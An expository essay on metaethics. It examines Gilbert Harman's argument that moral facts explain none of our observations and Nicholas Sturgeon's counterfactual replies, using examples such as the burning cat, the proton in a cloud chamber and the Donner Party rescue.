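# Do moral facts explain anything we observe, and could they be detected?

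## What would it take for a moral fact to explain an observation?

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that studies what it is for an act to be wrong, rather than which acts are wrong. It also covers what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could know. One of its main disputes over the past half-century is about whether moral facts explain anything. People often explain events in moral terms, saying that a regime fell because it was unjust or that a child did well because her parents were kind. In 1977 the American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Ethics and observation* that moral facts seem to play no part in explaining why people make the moral judgements they make. Harman thought that we need protons to explain why a physicist reports seeing one, but that we do not need wrongness to explain why a bystander thinks it wrong to burn a cat. Several philosophers who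 take moral facts to be part of nature, among them Nicholas Sturgeon, Peter Railton and Richard Boyd, replied that moral facts explain a good deal.

### Moral facts and moral explanations

A moral fact is whatever makes a moral claim true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) compares the claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. Taken at face value, both claims report how things are, and if Nigel does have the obligation, that is a moral fact. Some moral facts are particular (this theft was wrong) and some are general (genocide is wrong). A general one could hold even if nobody ever committed the act. Particular moral facts matter most for explanation because they concern events, which have effects.

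Philosophers also use the word "fact" in a thinner sense. Pekka Väyrynen, in *Varieties of Normative Explanation*, points out that "it is a fact that lying is wrong" may mean no more than "lying is wrong". Anyone who makes moral judgements believes in moral facts of that kind. The dispute over explanation is about facts in a stronger sense, as conditions of the world to which moral judgements might or might not respond.

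Explaining a moral fact is easily confused with using a moral fact to explain something else. Suppose Kim arrives late, and someone asks why that was wrong. "Because she promised to be on time" is a good answer. It explains a moral fact, but not causally. The promise makes the lateness wrong, but not in the way a spark makes a fire. Now suppose someone asks why Russian workers revolted in 1917 and is told that they had suffered injustice. Here the injustice is supposed to explain an uprising, which a person with no moral opinions could record.

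Only explanations like the one about the uprising are in dispute. Neil Sinclair (2012), in *Expressivist Explanations*, reserves the name "moral explanation" for those that use a moral term to explain a non-moral event, act or state of affairs. Sinclair notes that calling an act wrong because it is unjust merely uses one moral verdict to support another. Such a claim doesn't show that any moral fact made a difference to what happened. An encyclopedia article, *Moral Explanations*, uses the name more broadly. It includes both the claim that the injustice of slavery contributed to its demise, which is a moral explanation in Sinclair's sense, and the claim that diverting a runaway trolley is right because it leads to the morally best outcome, which is not.

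Some explanations cite a moral *belief* rather than a moral fact. If the workers revolted because they thought they had been wronged, that is a fact about their psychology, and even someone who holds that nothing is ever unjust can cite it. Sinclair thinks that not every moral explanation is shorthand for one about beliefs, and gives the case of Brian, who thrived because his parents treated him with decency. The decency could have helped Brian even if neither he nor his parents ever thought of it as decent. Sinclair leaves it to historians to decide whether injustice or the perception of injustice caused the revolution, which seems right, since philosophers have no special knowledge of what happened in 1917.

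### Observation, evidence and supervenience

A moral observation is a moral judgement that someone forms immediately on seeing something, without conscious reasoning. For example, a passenger on a bus sees a man shove an old woman out of her seat and immediately thinks "that's wrong". Calling this an observation does not mean that the passenger is right. It is still an observation even if she would have judged differently with a different upbringing, because, as Harman stressed, all observation depends on what the observer already believes. For example, seeing a child *as* a child requires some understanding of the stages of human life.

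Harman tests whether such a judgement is evidence of anything beyond the person who makes it by using inference to the best explanation. This is the rule that we may believe in whatever best explains our evidence. Someone who finds muddy paw prints on the kitchen floor, for example, concludes that the dog got in. Harman applies the rule to observations by treating the making of an observation as an event that needs explaining. The passenger had a certain thought at a certain moment. To explain why, we need the shove, her eyesight, and her moral outlook. If the best explanation also needs the wrongness of the shove, her thought is evidence of wrongness, much as the prints are evidence of the dog. If her outlook and the plain physical events are enough, her thought is evidence only about her and the shove.

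The permissive version of the rule allows belief in what best explains our experience. The strict version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* uses in setting out Harman's argument, forbids belief in any property that does not figure in such explanations. Getting from "moral facts explain nothing we observe" to "we should not believe in moral facts" requires the strict version, or something like it.

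The remaining concept is supervenience, which most of the parties accept. Natural facts are, roughly, those that scientific methods can establish. Moral facts supervene on them if two situations cannot differ morally without also differing in some natural respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that no other act could match this one in every natural respect, including the sum, the method, his customers' trust, what he did with the money and everything that followed, and yet be right. A few philosophers, such as Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen, dissent and give moral principles a weaker kind of necessity.

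Supervenience is a claim about which properties vary with which, and it leaves open why they do. Every set of properties supervenes on itself, for instance, and that explains nothing. But supervenience does make moral explanations hard to test. A chemist can test whether a catalyst matters by leaving it out and keeping the rest of the mixture the same, but nobody can remove the wrongness of the embezzlement while keeping all its other features the same.

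### Three questions

In *Moral explanation and moral objectivity* (1998), Peter Railton asked what the real issue is in disputes over moral explanation and answered, "There isn't one; there are many." Three of them matter most here: whether there are moral facts, whether they explain anything non-moral, and whether anyone could detect them, that is, find out that they hold, through their effects or in some other way. These are separate questions, though it is easy to run them together and argue that moral facts explain nothing, so nobody could detect them, and so there are none.

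Yet facts can exist without explaining any of our observations. Harman's own example was the average American citizen. If the average American drives to work, that does not explain why anyone sees a particular American getting into her car this morning. There are still facts about the average citizen, because we can define them exactly in terms of facts about individual citizens, and we can gather evidence for them by studying individuals. The example therefore refutes both steps of the tempting argument, because it shows that facts that explain no observation can be real and can even be known. Harman did not think moral facts could be defended in the same way. Nobody has an exact definition of wrongness in other terms, and he saw no practical use for wrongness in explaining what people observe.

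A fact can also explain something even if nobody can detect it. Suppose a ship sank six hundred years ago because of one rotten plank, killing everyone aboard. The rot explains the deaths, though nobody will ever find out. Similarly, if every village that rose against its lord had suffered both an unjust tax and a famine, the injustice might have caused the risings, but historians could not distinguish its effect from that of hunger using the surviving records.

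A yes to the second question does require a yes to the first, because what does not exist cannot explain anything. Whether detection requires explanation is more contentious. Sinclair holds that a person knows something only if the fact can explain why she judges it to be so, though he does not require the explanation to be causal. He suggests that Jane believes that 7+5=12 because 7+5 *is* 12, though no one supposes that the sum had a causal effect on her brain. If this condition is correct, anyone who claims moral knowledge is committed to answering yes to the second question, because a moral belief is a mental event, and so a non-moral thing that a moral fact must be able to explain.

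Harman and Sturgeon, the two main opponents, separated the question of whether there are moral facts from the question of whether they explain anything, though readers have often missed this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Does either moral realism or moral anti-realism explain the phenomena better*, Harman accepted that there are relational moral facts, which depend on people's aims. He challenged anyone who believes in moral facts to show how they relate to the non-moral facts that seem to explain everything already. Sturgeon, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), assumed for the sake of argument that there are moral facts and then asked whether they figure in good explanations of non-moral ones. His examples therefore suit a reader who grants that Hitler was depraved and wants to know whether the depravity explains anything, but they were not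 meant to persuade someone who thinks that nobody is depraved.

### Five positions

Reductive naturalism is the view that moral properties are identical to properties we can describe in non-moral terms. The standard example is the theory that goodness is pleasure, just as water is H2O. Non-reductive naturalism holds that moral properties are natural and made up of other natural properties, but not identical to any we can describe in non-moral terms. Its proponents usually compare moral properties to health, which is a natural property even though a healthy human and a healthy alien might have nothing physical in common. The view is also called Cornell realism, because several of its founders worked or studied at Cornell.

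Non-naturalism is the view that moral facts exist but are not natural facts. G. E. Moore gave the view its classic form in *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he argued that goodness is not identical to pleasure or any other natural property.

The last two positions reject moral facts. Expressivism holds that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval rather than describe moral facts. On this view, to call torture wrong is to take a stand against it, and the purpose of voicing such stands is to help people coordinate their attitudes and so their actions. Error theory holds that moral judgements are meant to describe moral facts but fail because there are none. J. L. Mackie, its best-known defender, thought that moral facts would have to give people reasons for action whatever they wanted, and doubted that anything could do that.

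| Position | Are there moral facts? | Do they explain anything non-moral? | Could we detect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductive naturalism | Yes | Yes: whatever the identical natural property explains | Yes, by studying that property |
| Non-reductive naturalism | Yes | Yes, as health explains energy and long life | Yes, through their typical causes and effects |
| Non-naturalism | Yes | Usually no | Yes, by intuition or reflection |
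| Expressivism | Only in the thin sense of "fact" | Moral explanations can be correct, but no separate moral reality stands behind them | There is nothing to detect, though talk of moral knowledge may survive |
| Error theory | No | No, though beliefs about them do | No |

The reductive naturalist can easily answer yes to the second question. If goodness is pleasure, then goodness explains whatever pleasure explains, including a child's smile. The hard part is showing that the two are identical, and a critic who doubts it will say that pleasure alone explained the smile.

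Cornell realists cannot point to a simpler property in this way, so they compare detecting goodness to detecting health. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) explains, there is no one way that healthy people look, but rosy cheeks and a spring in the step are signs of health because health typically causes them. On this view, goodness also has typical effects, such as human flourishing or political peace, and we detect it by looking for them. This works only for someone who already has justified beliefs about what goodness tends to cause, and a sceptic will ask where those beliefs came from. Boyd replies that scientists also rely on background theory whenever they interpret an instrument. That is true, but it helps only if the moral background theory is justified in something like the way the scientific one is.

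The non-naturalist's "usually no" is partly a matter of definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on non-naturalism collects many definitions of "natural". One counts a property as natural if it appears in scientific explanations, and another if it confers causal powers. On either definition, a non-natural property cannot be a cause, regardless of the case. Other definitions leave more room for non-natural causes. A non-naturalist who thinks moral facts are causally inert still has to explain why intuition would be any guide to them, since a match between our intuitions and facts that never affect us looks like a coincidence.

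Expressivism is the hardest of the five to place. Sinclair distinguishes two senses in which an expressivist might be said to deny that there are moral features. Expressivists believe that there is no distinct realm of moral facts to which our judgements respond, but not that it is never correct to call anything unjust. An expressivist can therefore sincerely agree that injustice led to the revolution. If Sinclair is right, we cannot settle whether expressivism is true just by observing that people give and accept moral explanations.

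The list is not complete, because someone could answer yes to all three questions and still not be what many philosophers call a moral realist. Suppose an act's wrongness just consisted in most people disapproving of it. There would then be moral facts, they would explain a great deal about how people behave, and an opinion poll could detect them. Yet many philosophers would not call this moral realism, because they reserve that name for the view that moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes.

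## Why did Gilbert Harman think that moral facts explain none of our observations?

Harman set out his challenge in *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of his introductory book *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He begins by asking whether we can test moral principles the way scientists test theirs. He answers that we can test them against our judgements about particular cases, but apparently not against the world. In the second chapter he considers how much that matters, and readers who stop before it tend to misunderstand what he believed.

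### What Harman grants

Harman starts with the principle that if you must choose between five people living and one dying, or one living and five dying, you should always choose to have five live. Suppose six accident victims arrive in an emergency room. The doctor can save the worst injured by devoting everything to him, or let him die and save the other five. It seems right to save the five, which confirms the principle. Now suppose that five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man with the right tissue type is in the hospital for routine tests. The doctor could save the five by cutting him up. The principle implies that the doctor should do it, but surely the doctor must not. Harman counts this case as disconfirming the principle.

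These are thought experiments, which physicists also use. Physicists compare a hypothesis with their sense of what ought to happen, acquired from long familiarity with current theory. But a physicist can go on to do a real experiment, and it is not obvious what a moral philosopher could do instead.

Harman thinks that people observe wrongness all the time. If you round a corner and see some young hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight, you can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. So, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* points out, he does not argue that observation can show only what did happen and never what should have happened.

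You see that an act is wrong only because you already hold certain moral views, but Harman thinks all observation depends on prior beliefs in this way. Someone with different theories would see something else, even if the same pattern of light fell on their retinas.

Harman also allows that observations and principles can correct each other. If your immediate reaction to a case conflicts with your principle, you may give up the principle or keep it and decide that you were biased. Scientists face the same choice when a reading doesn't fit their theory. So Harman's complaint is not that moral observation depends on theory or that moral principles are immune to counterexamples.

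### The cat and the proton

Harman's complaint is about what explains the observation. A physicist watching a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which a charged particle leaves a visible trail, sees a trail and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton." Her training is part of the reason she thinks this, since a layman would have seen only a white streak. But if her training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would be no evidence of a proton. Similarly, if a trainee is so eager that he announces a proton at every smudge on the glass, his announcements are no evidence of protons, because his eagerness is enough to explain them.

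We can now state Harman's argument in steps, with a bystander who sees the cat and thinks "that's wrong" in place of the physicist.

1. Someone's making an observation supports a theory only if the theory helps to explain why she made it.
2. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, which caused the trail that she saw.
3. Her having the thought is therefore evidence of a proton. It also supports her theory, to the extent that the theory explains the proton's presence better than its rivals do.
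4. The best explanation of the bystander's thought includes the fire, the bystander's eyesight and the bystander's moral outlook. Adding that the act really was wrong does not improve it.
5. The bystander's having the thought is therefore evidence about the fire and about the bystander, but not about wrongness.
6. Other moral observations are like this one, so they do not support moral theories in the way that scientific observations support scientific theories.

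Harman's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that wrongness adds nothing to the explanation. He gives two reasons for this claim. The explanation seems complete without wrongness, and it would work equally well whether the bystander's judgement was true or false. There also seems to be no way for the wrongness of an act to affect anyone's eyes or ears, whereas a proton can do so by leaving a trail that reflects light. Neither reason is a proof, and Harman doesn't present them as proofs. He repeatedly uses "seems" and "appears" in the chapter, and he goes on to ask whether the appearance is correct.

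Harman's claim has to be that no explanation of the bystander's thought that cites wrongness is better than the best one that leaves it out. It isn't enough that we can explain the thought without mentioning wrongness, because we can also explain the physicist's thought without mentioning protons, for example by supposing that she is dreaming. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that if the mere availability of such an explanation counted against moral facts, it would count against physical facts as well. The two cases differ because the proton is a better explanation of the physicist's thought than the dream is.

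A handout from the same course suggests some cases that might be harder for Harman to explain. Sometimes an experience changes a person's moral outlook, as when someone who has always defended a practice sees it up close and is appalled. Her old outlook can hardly explain that reaction, since it was one that permitted the practice. Perhaps she perceived the practice's wrongness. But Harman can appeal to other parts of her psychology, such as a sympathy for people in pain that she already had but that nothing had triggered before. That seems at least as good an explanation, though it makes Harman's account less simple than the cat example suggests, because "moral sensibility" then has to cover whatever in a person might produce a moral judgement, including feelings that conflict with her principles.

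### Two senses of "observation"

Harman can consistently say both that we can test moral principles by observation and that we cannot, because he distinguishes two meanings of "observation". It can mean what someone judges, in this case that the children are acting wrongly, or the event of someone's judging it, which happened in a particular person's head at a particular moment.

Moral principles may well explain what the bystander judges. If causing unnecessary suffering is wrong, that explains why burning the cat is wrong, so the wrongness of burning the cat is some evidence for the principle. The case of the patient in Room 306 tests a principle in this way. But the principle does not seem to explain why the bystander thought that burning the cat was wrong.

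In the physicist's case, the theory explains the proton, the proton explains the trail, and the trail explains her thought. Similarly, a moral principle explains the wrongness of the act, but the wrongness does not seem to explain the burning, which is what the bystander sees.

In *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, John Tilley (2020) states the demand more exactly. On his version, our belief in a supposed moral fact is credible if and only if that fact explains why someone holds a moral belief.

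Elizabeth Tropman objects that this demand defeats itself. Suppose we ask whether the justice of Alice's act explains why Charles believes it was just. Tropman thinks that explaining Charles's belief could give us moral knowledge only if his belief were already credible, but we were trying to find out whether such beliefs are credible. Tilley replies that Tropman gives no argument for this, and that her point has to concern the existence of the belief rather than what Charles believes. I find Tilley more convincing. If a toddler shouts "doggy!" and the best explanation is that a dog has come into the garden, her shout is evidence of a dog, even if nobody had any prior reason to trust her about dogs.

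### Doing something because it is wrong

Harman considers one way a moral fact might help explain an observation. Perhaps the children are perverse and set fire to the cat because it is wrong. The wrongness would then explain the burning, and the burning would explain the bystander's thought, so the moral principle would be connected to an observer.

He thinks this is probably an illusion, because what moves the children is their *belief* that the act is wrong. Similarly, a boy who has somehow come to think it wicked to step on cracks in the pavement may do it for the thrill. Stepping on cracks isn't wrong, yet the explanation of his behaviour has the same form as that of the cat-burners'.

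The reply has some force, but it does not explain why the children believe that burning cats is wrong. If the wrongness of cruelty helped to produce that belief, it would still be in the causal chain, as an earlier cause. Harman would presumably say that the children's upbringing explains their belief, just as the bystander's upbringing explains hers. So the perverse children do not give him an independent argument, because anyone who doubted what he said about the bystander will doubt what he says about them.

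### Black holes and numbers

Many respectable hypotheses have no direct connection with observation. Harman mentions black holes, which let no signal escape from inside. Physicists test claims about them indirectly, through a larger theory that has observable consequences.

Mathematics is a more serious comparison, since numbers, like moral facts, cannot affect our senses. If moral facts were suspect for that reason alone, numbers would be equally suspect. Harman answers that scientists constantly use mathematics to explain what they observe. An observation is evidence for whatever best explains it, so observations indirectly support mathematics. Scientists never seem to need purely moral assumptions in this way, so ethics has less support from observation than either mathematics or physics.

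This shows that Harman's standard allows us to accept a fact because it contributes to explanations, even if it causes nothing. Some later defenders of moral facts have used the comparison with mathematics as a model and looked for a purpose other than explanation for which moral facts might be indispensable.

### Why the argument does not lead straight to nihilism

In the second chapter Harman asks whether we should conclude that there are no moral facts. He calls this conclusion nihilism, and it would account for the broken chain. Extreme nihilists think that we should give up morality as an atheist gives up religion. They have to accept that slavery was not unjust, which is hard to believe, though Harman remarks that people once found it hard to believe that the earth was round. Moderate nihilists keep moral judgements but take them to express feelings or issue commands. In their view,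 a moral judgement can no more explain an observation than "Alas!" or "Close the door!" can. This earlier view is related to the expressivism that philosophers such as Sinclair discuss.

Harman then sets out the argument for nihilism. It starts from the claim that no moral hypothesis ever contributes to explaining anyone's observations, and concludes that nothing supports our moral views. To reach that conclusion, it also needs the premise that we can have evidence for a kind of hypothesis only if hypotheses of that kind sometimes help explain what we observe. Harman rejects this premise as "too strong", using the average American citizen as a counterexample. The "only if" in Tilley's version of the demand is therefore stronger than anything Harman finally accepts.

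This problem does not arise for the average citizen, because facts about her are reducible to facts about individual citizens. By "reducible" Harman means that facts of one kind consist in facts of another kind and are not additional to them. His other example is colour. We might one day explain why a lemon looks yellow entirely in terms of its surface, the light and the workings of the eye and brain, without ever saying that it *is* yellow. We would then conclude that the lemon's colour consists in facts of these kinds, not that lemons have no colour.

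A reduction in this sense does not have to preserve the meanings of words. Critics of naturalism often argue that, whatever natural feature an act has, one can still sensibly ask whether one ought to do it, so having that feature cannot be the same thing as being what one ought to do. This is called the open question argument. Harman replies that someone ignorant of chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H2O, even though it is. At most, the argument refutes the view that moral words are synonymous with natural descriptions, and even then critics would have to show that the question is always open.

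### Could moral facts be like facts about watches?

Harman thinks that reduction works quite well for some evaluations. A good watch keeps accurate time, and a good heart pumps blood without faltering. Whether this watch is a good one is a factual question. Its goodness may not explain anything I observe, but its accuracy explains why it keeps matching the time announced on the radio, and perhaps its goodness consists in facts such as its accuracy. Where a thing has no function, we judge it by the interests it serves, as with a good meal or a good swim. We evaluate people in roles similarly, as when we say that a thief ought to wear gloves.

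The proposal that a person ought to do whatever would answer to the relevant interests also does not resolve the case of the patient in Room 306. His interests conflict with those of the five people who need his organs, and the proposal does not settle how to weigh them. One could define "ought" so that people ought to do whatever satisfies the most interests, but then the doctor ought to cut him up, which is not what anyone ordinarily means by "ought". Harman thinks that a person who adopts this definition and drops the ordinary notion has given up morality rather than explained it.

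He does not think the difficulty is fatal. We can't say in general whether a tough diver's watch is better than a delicate dress watch either, and we often can't spell out which interests make one teacher better than another. A vague question can still be factual, such as whether a slightly ajar door is shut. Moral facts might consist in facts about interests, roles and functions in a way we can describe only roughly.

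But the roughness is a problem. We accept facts about the average citizen because we can define them precisely. We cannot define colours precisely, but we accept facts about them because they are useful in practice. It is much easier to say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue than to describe its surface in physical detail. To Harman, moral facts seem to have neither advantage. He thinks it always seems more accurate to explain a moral observation by citing the observer's moral views than by citing what is actually right or wrong. He concludes that it "remains problematic" whether we have any reason to believe in moral facts.

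Harman's critics had most reason to attack his claim about usefulness, because it concerns the explanations that people actually find worth giving, and he supports it only with explanations of moral judgements. People also cite moral facts to explain revolts, friendships and the fall of governments. A moral fact that was useless for explaining the bystander's thought might still be useful for explaining those.

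### The moral facts that Harman accepted

Harman accepts relational moral facts later in the same book, so it is wrong to read him as denying moral facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes there that we have "empirical evidence" for them. By then he prefers to reduce moral facts to facts about what people have reason to do, rather than to facts about functions and interests. What a person has reason to do depends on her aims and goals, which are part of her psychology, and nobody doubts that psychology helps to explain what people think and do.

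Harman therefore answers his own challenge. *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (Cline 2015) describes him as a reductive naturalist, who thinks moral properties do figure in our best explanations because they are identical to less puzzling properties that figure in them. His first chapter's claims about how things seem concern moral facts that nobody has yet shown to be identical to less puzzling ones.

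Harman thought that wrongness is relational in the way that motion is. In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, he imagines Jill looking down from Saturn and saying that Harman is moving. He is moving relative to her surroundings but not relative to his own. Neither judgement is mistaken, and there is no further question about whether he is *really* moving. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman sets out a view he calls moral judgment relativism, on which a moral judgement makes implicit reference to some person, group or set of moral standards. Nuccetelli and Seay (2012), in *Naturalism, absolutism, relativism*, quote him as saying it had always seemed obvious to him that morality arises from "some sort of convention or understanding among people", and that different people arrive at different understandings.

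On this view, burning the cat would be wrong relative to an understanding that the bystander shares with the people around her. That is a fact about human beings, and it is easy to see how it could influence someone who grew up among them. But many people will feel that this is not the kind of wrongness they had in mind. They thought burning cats was wrong whatever anyone had agreed, even for people whose aims it suited.

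Harman thought the burden of proof lay with believers in objective moral facts. Kant held that reason alone gives everyone certain moral reasons, whatever they want. Harman replied that Kant had to show how reason could do this, and that neither Kant nor anyone else had managed it. Not all believers in objective moral facts need to accept this burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a utilitarian who identifies rightness with maximising happiness and sees nothing mysterious about that.

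Whether Harman was a moral realist matters less, and the answer depends partly on what "realist" means. He thought that we make moral facts ourselves, so some philosophers classify him as an anti-realist. Kagan, in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, argues that the most common form of relativism, on which people ought roughly to follow their society's code, seems to be a kind of realism.

### How could wrongness affect Jane?

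Harman returned to the subject in *Moral Explanations of Natural Facts* (1986), after Sturgeon replied that the bystander would not have thought the act wrong if it had not been wrong. In this paper's version of the example, Albert sets fire to a cat for fun, and Jane, the bystander, sees him do it and disapproves.

Harman now says that we need a believable account of how the actual wrongness of Albert's act could help explain Jane's disapproval. We could invent one in which wrongness alters the light that travels from the act to Jane's eyes, making her recoil. If that were true, we could test moral claims by observation, but nobody believes it. We already have a believable account for the proton, because physicists can describe how a charged particle produces a trail and how light from the trail reaches the observer.

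This is a better challenge than the one in the 1977 chapter. There Harman invited readers to agree that they could leave wrongness out of the explanation, and a reader who was convinced that it belonged there could refuse. Now he asks such a reader to say how wrongness contributes to the explanation. A reduction would be one way to answer. If the wrongness of Albert's act just consisted in his causing an animal agony for his own amusement, Jane could perceive it as she perceives anything else, by watching Albert and hearing the cat.

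Harman suspected that some kind of reduction was possible. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also wanted it to explain why moral facts seem to matter so much to us in practice, which is harder. We can easily see how the cat's agony could affect Jane, but it is less clear why someone indifferent to that agony would have a reason to stop causing it.

The 1986 challenge also raises the question of how complete an account must be to meet it. Economists can explain how inflation affects a shopper through the prices on the shelves, although nobody can define inflation in terms of the movements of particles. If a believer in moral facts could give an equally ordinary account of how injustice or cruelty leads people to notice it, it would be unreasonable to also demand an exact definition of wrongness.

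## Would we still judge cruelty wrong if it were not wrong?

Harman wrote in 1977 that whether the bystander's thought is true seems irrelevant to explaining why she had it. In *Moral Explanations* (1985), Nicholas Sturgeon took this to imply that she would have thought the act wrong even if it had not been wrong. He replied that this implication is usually false, because if the children had not been acting wrongly, they would have been doing something else, and she would probably have judged it differently.

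Sturgeon also thought Harman had committed himself to more than he said. Harman wrote only about judgements people make on the spot. But suppose Hitler's depravity helps explain why he ordered the murder of the Jews. The orders help explain why people who learn of them think him depraved, so his depravity helps explain their belief. Anyone who denies that moral facts explain moral beliefs therefore seems committed to denying that they explain the conduct that gives rise to those beliefs. That would rule out explaining what people do by their moral character, which nearly everyone does.

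### The counterfactual test

Sturgeon, as MIT OpenCourseWare quotes him, starts from the principle that if an assumption is "completely irrelevant to the explanation" of a fact, the fact would have held even if the assumption had been false, and we could have explained it just as well. So if the fact would not have held if the assumption had been false, the assumption is not completely irrelevant. For example, a red car that skids on ice would have skidded just the same if it had been blue, but not if the road had been dry.

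*What's your evidence?* (2005), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, gives a stronger version, in which one thing is relevant to another if and only if the second would not have been there without the first. This is too strong. Suppose two boys throw stones at a window, and the first stone breaks it just before the second would have. The window would have broken without the first stone, but that stone still explains why it broke. Sturgeon's wording avoids this problem because he does not claim that something must make a difference to be relevant.

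Sturgeon thinks that burning the cat is wrong because it is pointless cruelty, so if it had not been wrong, the children would not have been doing anything pointlessly cruel. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), a set of course notes, suggests that they might have been petting the cat instead. The bystander would then not have thought "that's wrong", so the wrongness passes the test.

Hitler's depravity also passes this test. If he had not been depraved, he would have lacked the racist, paranoid and self-aggrandising traits that led him to order the extermination of the Jews. He would not have ordered it, and we would probably not think him depraved.

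Sturgeon's third case concerns the Donner Party, a group of emigrants bound for California who were trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47. A naval officer, Passed Midshipman Woodworth, was supposed to lead a rescue, but many people died who might have been saved. The historian Bernard DeVoto concluded that Woodworth was no damned good. According to the Pomona notes, he was vain, indecisive, unwilling to follow through on his commitments and indifferent to the people he was supposed to help. Sturgeon thinks that Woodworth's being no good helps to explain both the deaths and DeVoto's opinion of him. A better man would have lacked at least some of these faults, so he would probably have tried harder to reach the emigrants, and DeVoto would have had less reason to condemn him.

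### Gilbert and the scripture

Some people would judge an act wrong even if it were not. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout on Sturgeon describes someone who hates children and assumes that any children having fun are doing something wrong. He condemns children for burning a cat, but he would also have condemned them for petting it, so the wrongness of burning it does not explain his judgement. Whether a particular person's judgement depends on the moral facts is usually an empirical question.

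Sinclair gives a subtler example, in which Gilbert judges that setting fire to cats is wrong. Since his judgement is about a kind of act, we have to imagine that acts of this kind are permissible, not just that some children did something else. Suppose that setting fire to cats is wrong because it causes unnecessary pain. It might then be permissible in a world where, as in Greek myth, fire does not consume. If Gilbert objects to the pain, he would not object to setting fire to cats in that world. But if he objects because he thinks divine scripture forbids it, he would still object there, since the scripture would be the same. In that case, his judgement about the actual world is true, but the wrongness of setting fire to cats does not explain why he makes it.

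This result depends on a moral assumption about what makes burning cats wrong. If God's commands made it wrong, the pious Gilbert's judgement would depend on its wrongness, but the judgement of a Gilbert who cared only about pain would not. So nobody can apply the test without already holding some moral views.

Sinclair also shows that passing the test does not favour moral facts over expressivism. Anyone who uses moral words competently has to apply them in the same way to acts she thinks are alike in every natural respect. An expressivist can therefore agree that if setting fire to cats were permissible, it would cause the cats no unnecessary pain, and that Gilbert would then not condemn it.

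### Two ways to imagine that the act was not wrong

So far we have imagined that the act was not wrong by imagining a different act, as supervenience requires. But Harman may have meant a case in which the gasoline, the flames, the cat's agony and the children's amusement were exactly as they were, yet none of it was wrong. The bystander would still have thought the act wrong, because nothing that could affect her eyes, her ears or her moral outlook would have changed. Similarly, if Hitler had had the same psychology and given the same orders without being depraved, we would still think him depraved.

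Sturgeon grants all of this, but objects that to suppose the children's act was not wrong, we must suppose that our moral views are badly mistaken. We think that pointless cruelty is wrong, and that anyone who orders the extermination of millions of people is depraved. If these views are true, the children could not have done exactly what they did without doing wrong. So asking what we would think if the same act were not wrong means asking what we would think if our views were false. We would still hold those views, and so would still judge the act wrong.

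The proton fails the test if we treat it the same way. Suppose that physicists are badly mistaken about what such trails indicate, and that no proton made this one. Given her training, the physicist who saw it would still have thought, "There goes a proton." We take the proton to be relevant because we trust her theory, which says that there would have been no trail without a proton. Wrongness also passes the test if we trust our moral outlook, and both fail if we trust neither the theory nor the outlook, so Harman has not found a difference between ethics and physics.

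Sturgeon restated the point in Dreier's collection *Contemporary Debates in Moral Theory* (2006). Sometimes we want the safest explanation, the one least likely to be mistaken. The safest explanation of the physicist's thought mentions the trail and her training but leaves out the proton, just as the safest explanation of the bystander's thought leaves out wrongness. But scientists usually want to fit an observation into a broader picture of the world, and to do that they have to risk being mistaken.

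A sceptic may think this makes the test too easy to pass. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that things burn by releasing a substance called phlogiston. One of them could have argued that a log without phlogiston would not have burned, and so he would not have thought it contained any. Phlogiston does not exist, yet it passes the test if we trust his theory, so passing cannot show that a theory deserves our trust.

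Sturgeon can accept this, because he was not trying to prove that there are moral facts. Viggiano (2007), in *Moral Explanations and Ethical Naturalism*, reads him as replying that there is no neutral standpoint from which to decide whether moral facts are relevant. If we had good reason to distrust our moral views, we should also distrust explanations that rely on them, but Harman has not given us such a reason. Sturgeon thought the only sceptical argument with independent weight was that moral disputes are so hard to settle. The comparison with phlogiston still suggests that a critic needs a better explanation to replace the moral one. Chemists gave up phlogiston when they had a better explanation of burning, and Harman thinks the bystander's psychology explains her thought better than an account that adds wrongness.

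### Is dependence enough for explanation?

A more serious objection is that something can pass the test without explaining anything. Suppose a bomb explodes with a bright flash and kills a man. If there had been no flash, there would have been no explosion, and he would have lived. His death seems to depend on the flash, even though the blast killed him.

One could reply that we should imagine removing only the flash. If someone had covered the bomb with a cloth that hid the light but didn't stop the blast, the man would still have died, which shows that the flash was harmless. But we can't remove wrongness on its own, because it supervenes on the act's other features. To imagine that burning the cat was not wrong, we have to imagine away the cruelty, and that alone would change the bystander's mind. So if she reacts to cruelty, the wrongness will pass the test whether or not it contributes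 anything to her judgment.

The lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give an example closer to the moral case. Donald shouts "Boo!" in a crowded room, which is rude, and a tape recorder picks up the sound. If he had not been rude, he would not have shouted, and there would be no "Boo!" on the tape. His rudeness passes the test even though the recorder responded only to the noise.

But the bystander's judgement, unlike the tape recording, depends on whether Donald is being rude and not just on how loud he is. If he had shouted just as loudly during a children's game, the recorder would have picked up the same sound, but the bystander would not have thought him rude. Sturgeon similarly says that most people are reasonably sensitive to the difference between right and wrong acts, so their moral judgements vary, often accurately, from case to case. This is better evidence than a single counterfactual,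 though it still does not show that people respond to wrongness rather than to features such as cruelty that make acts wrong.

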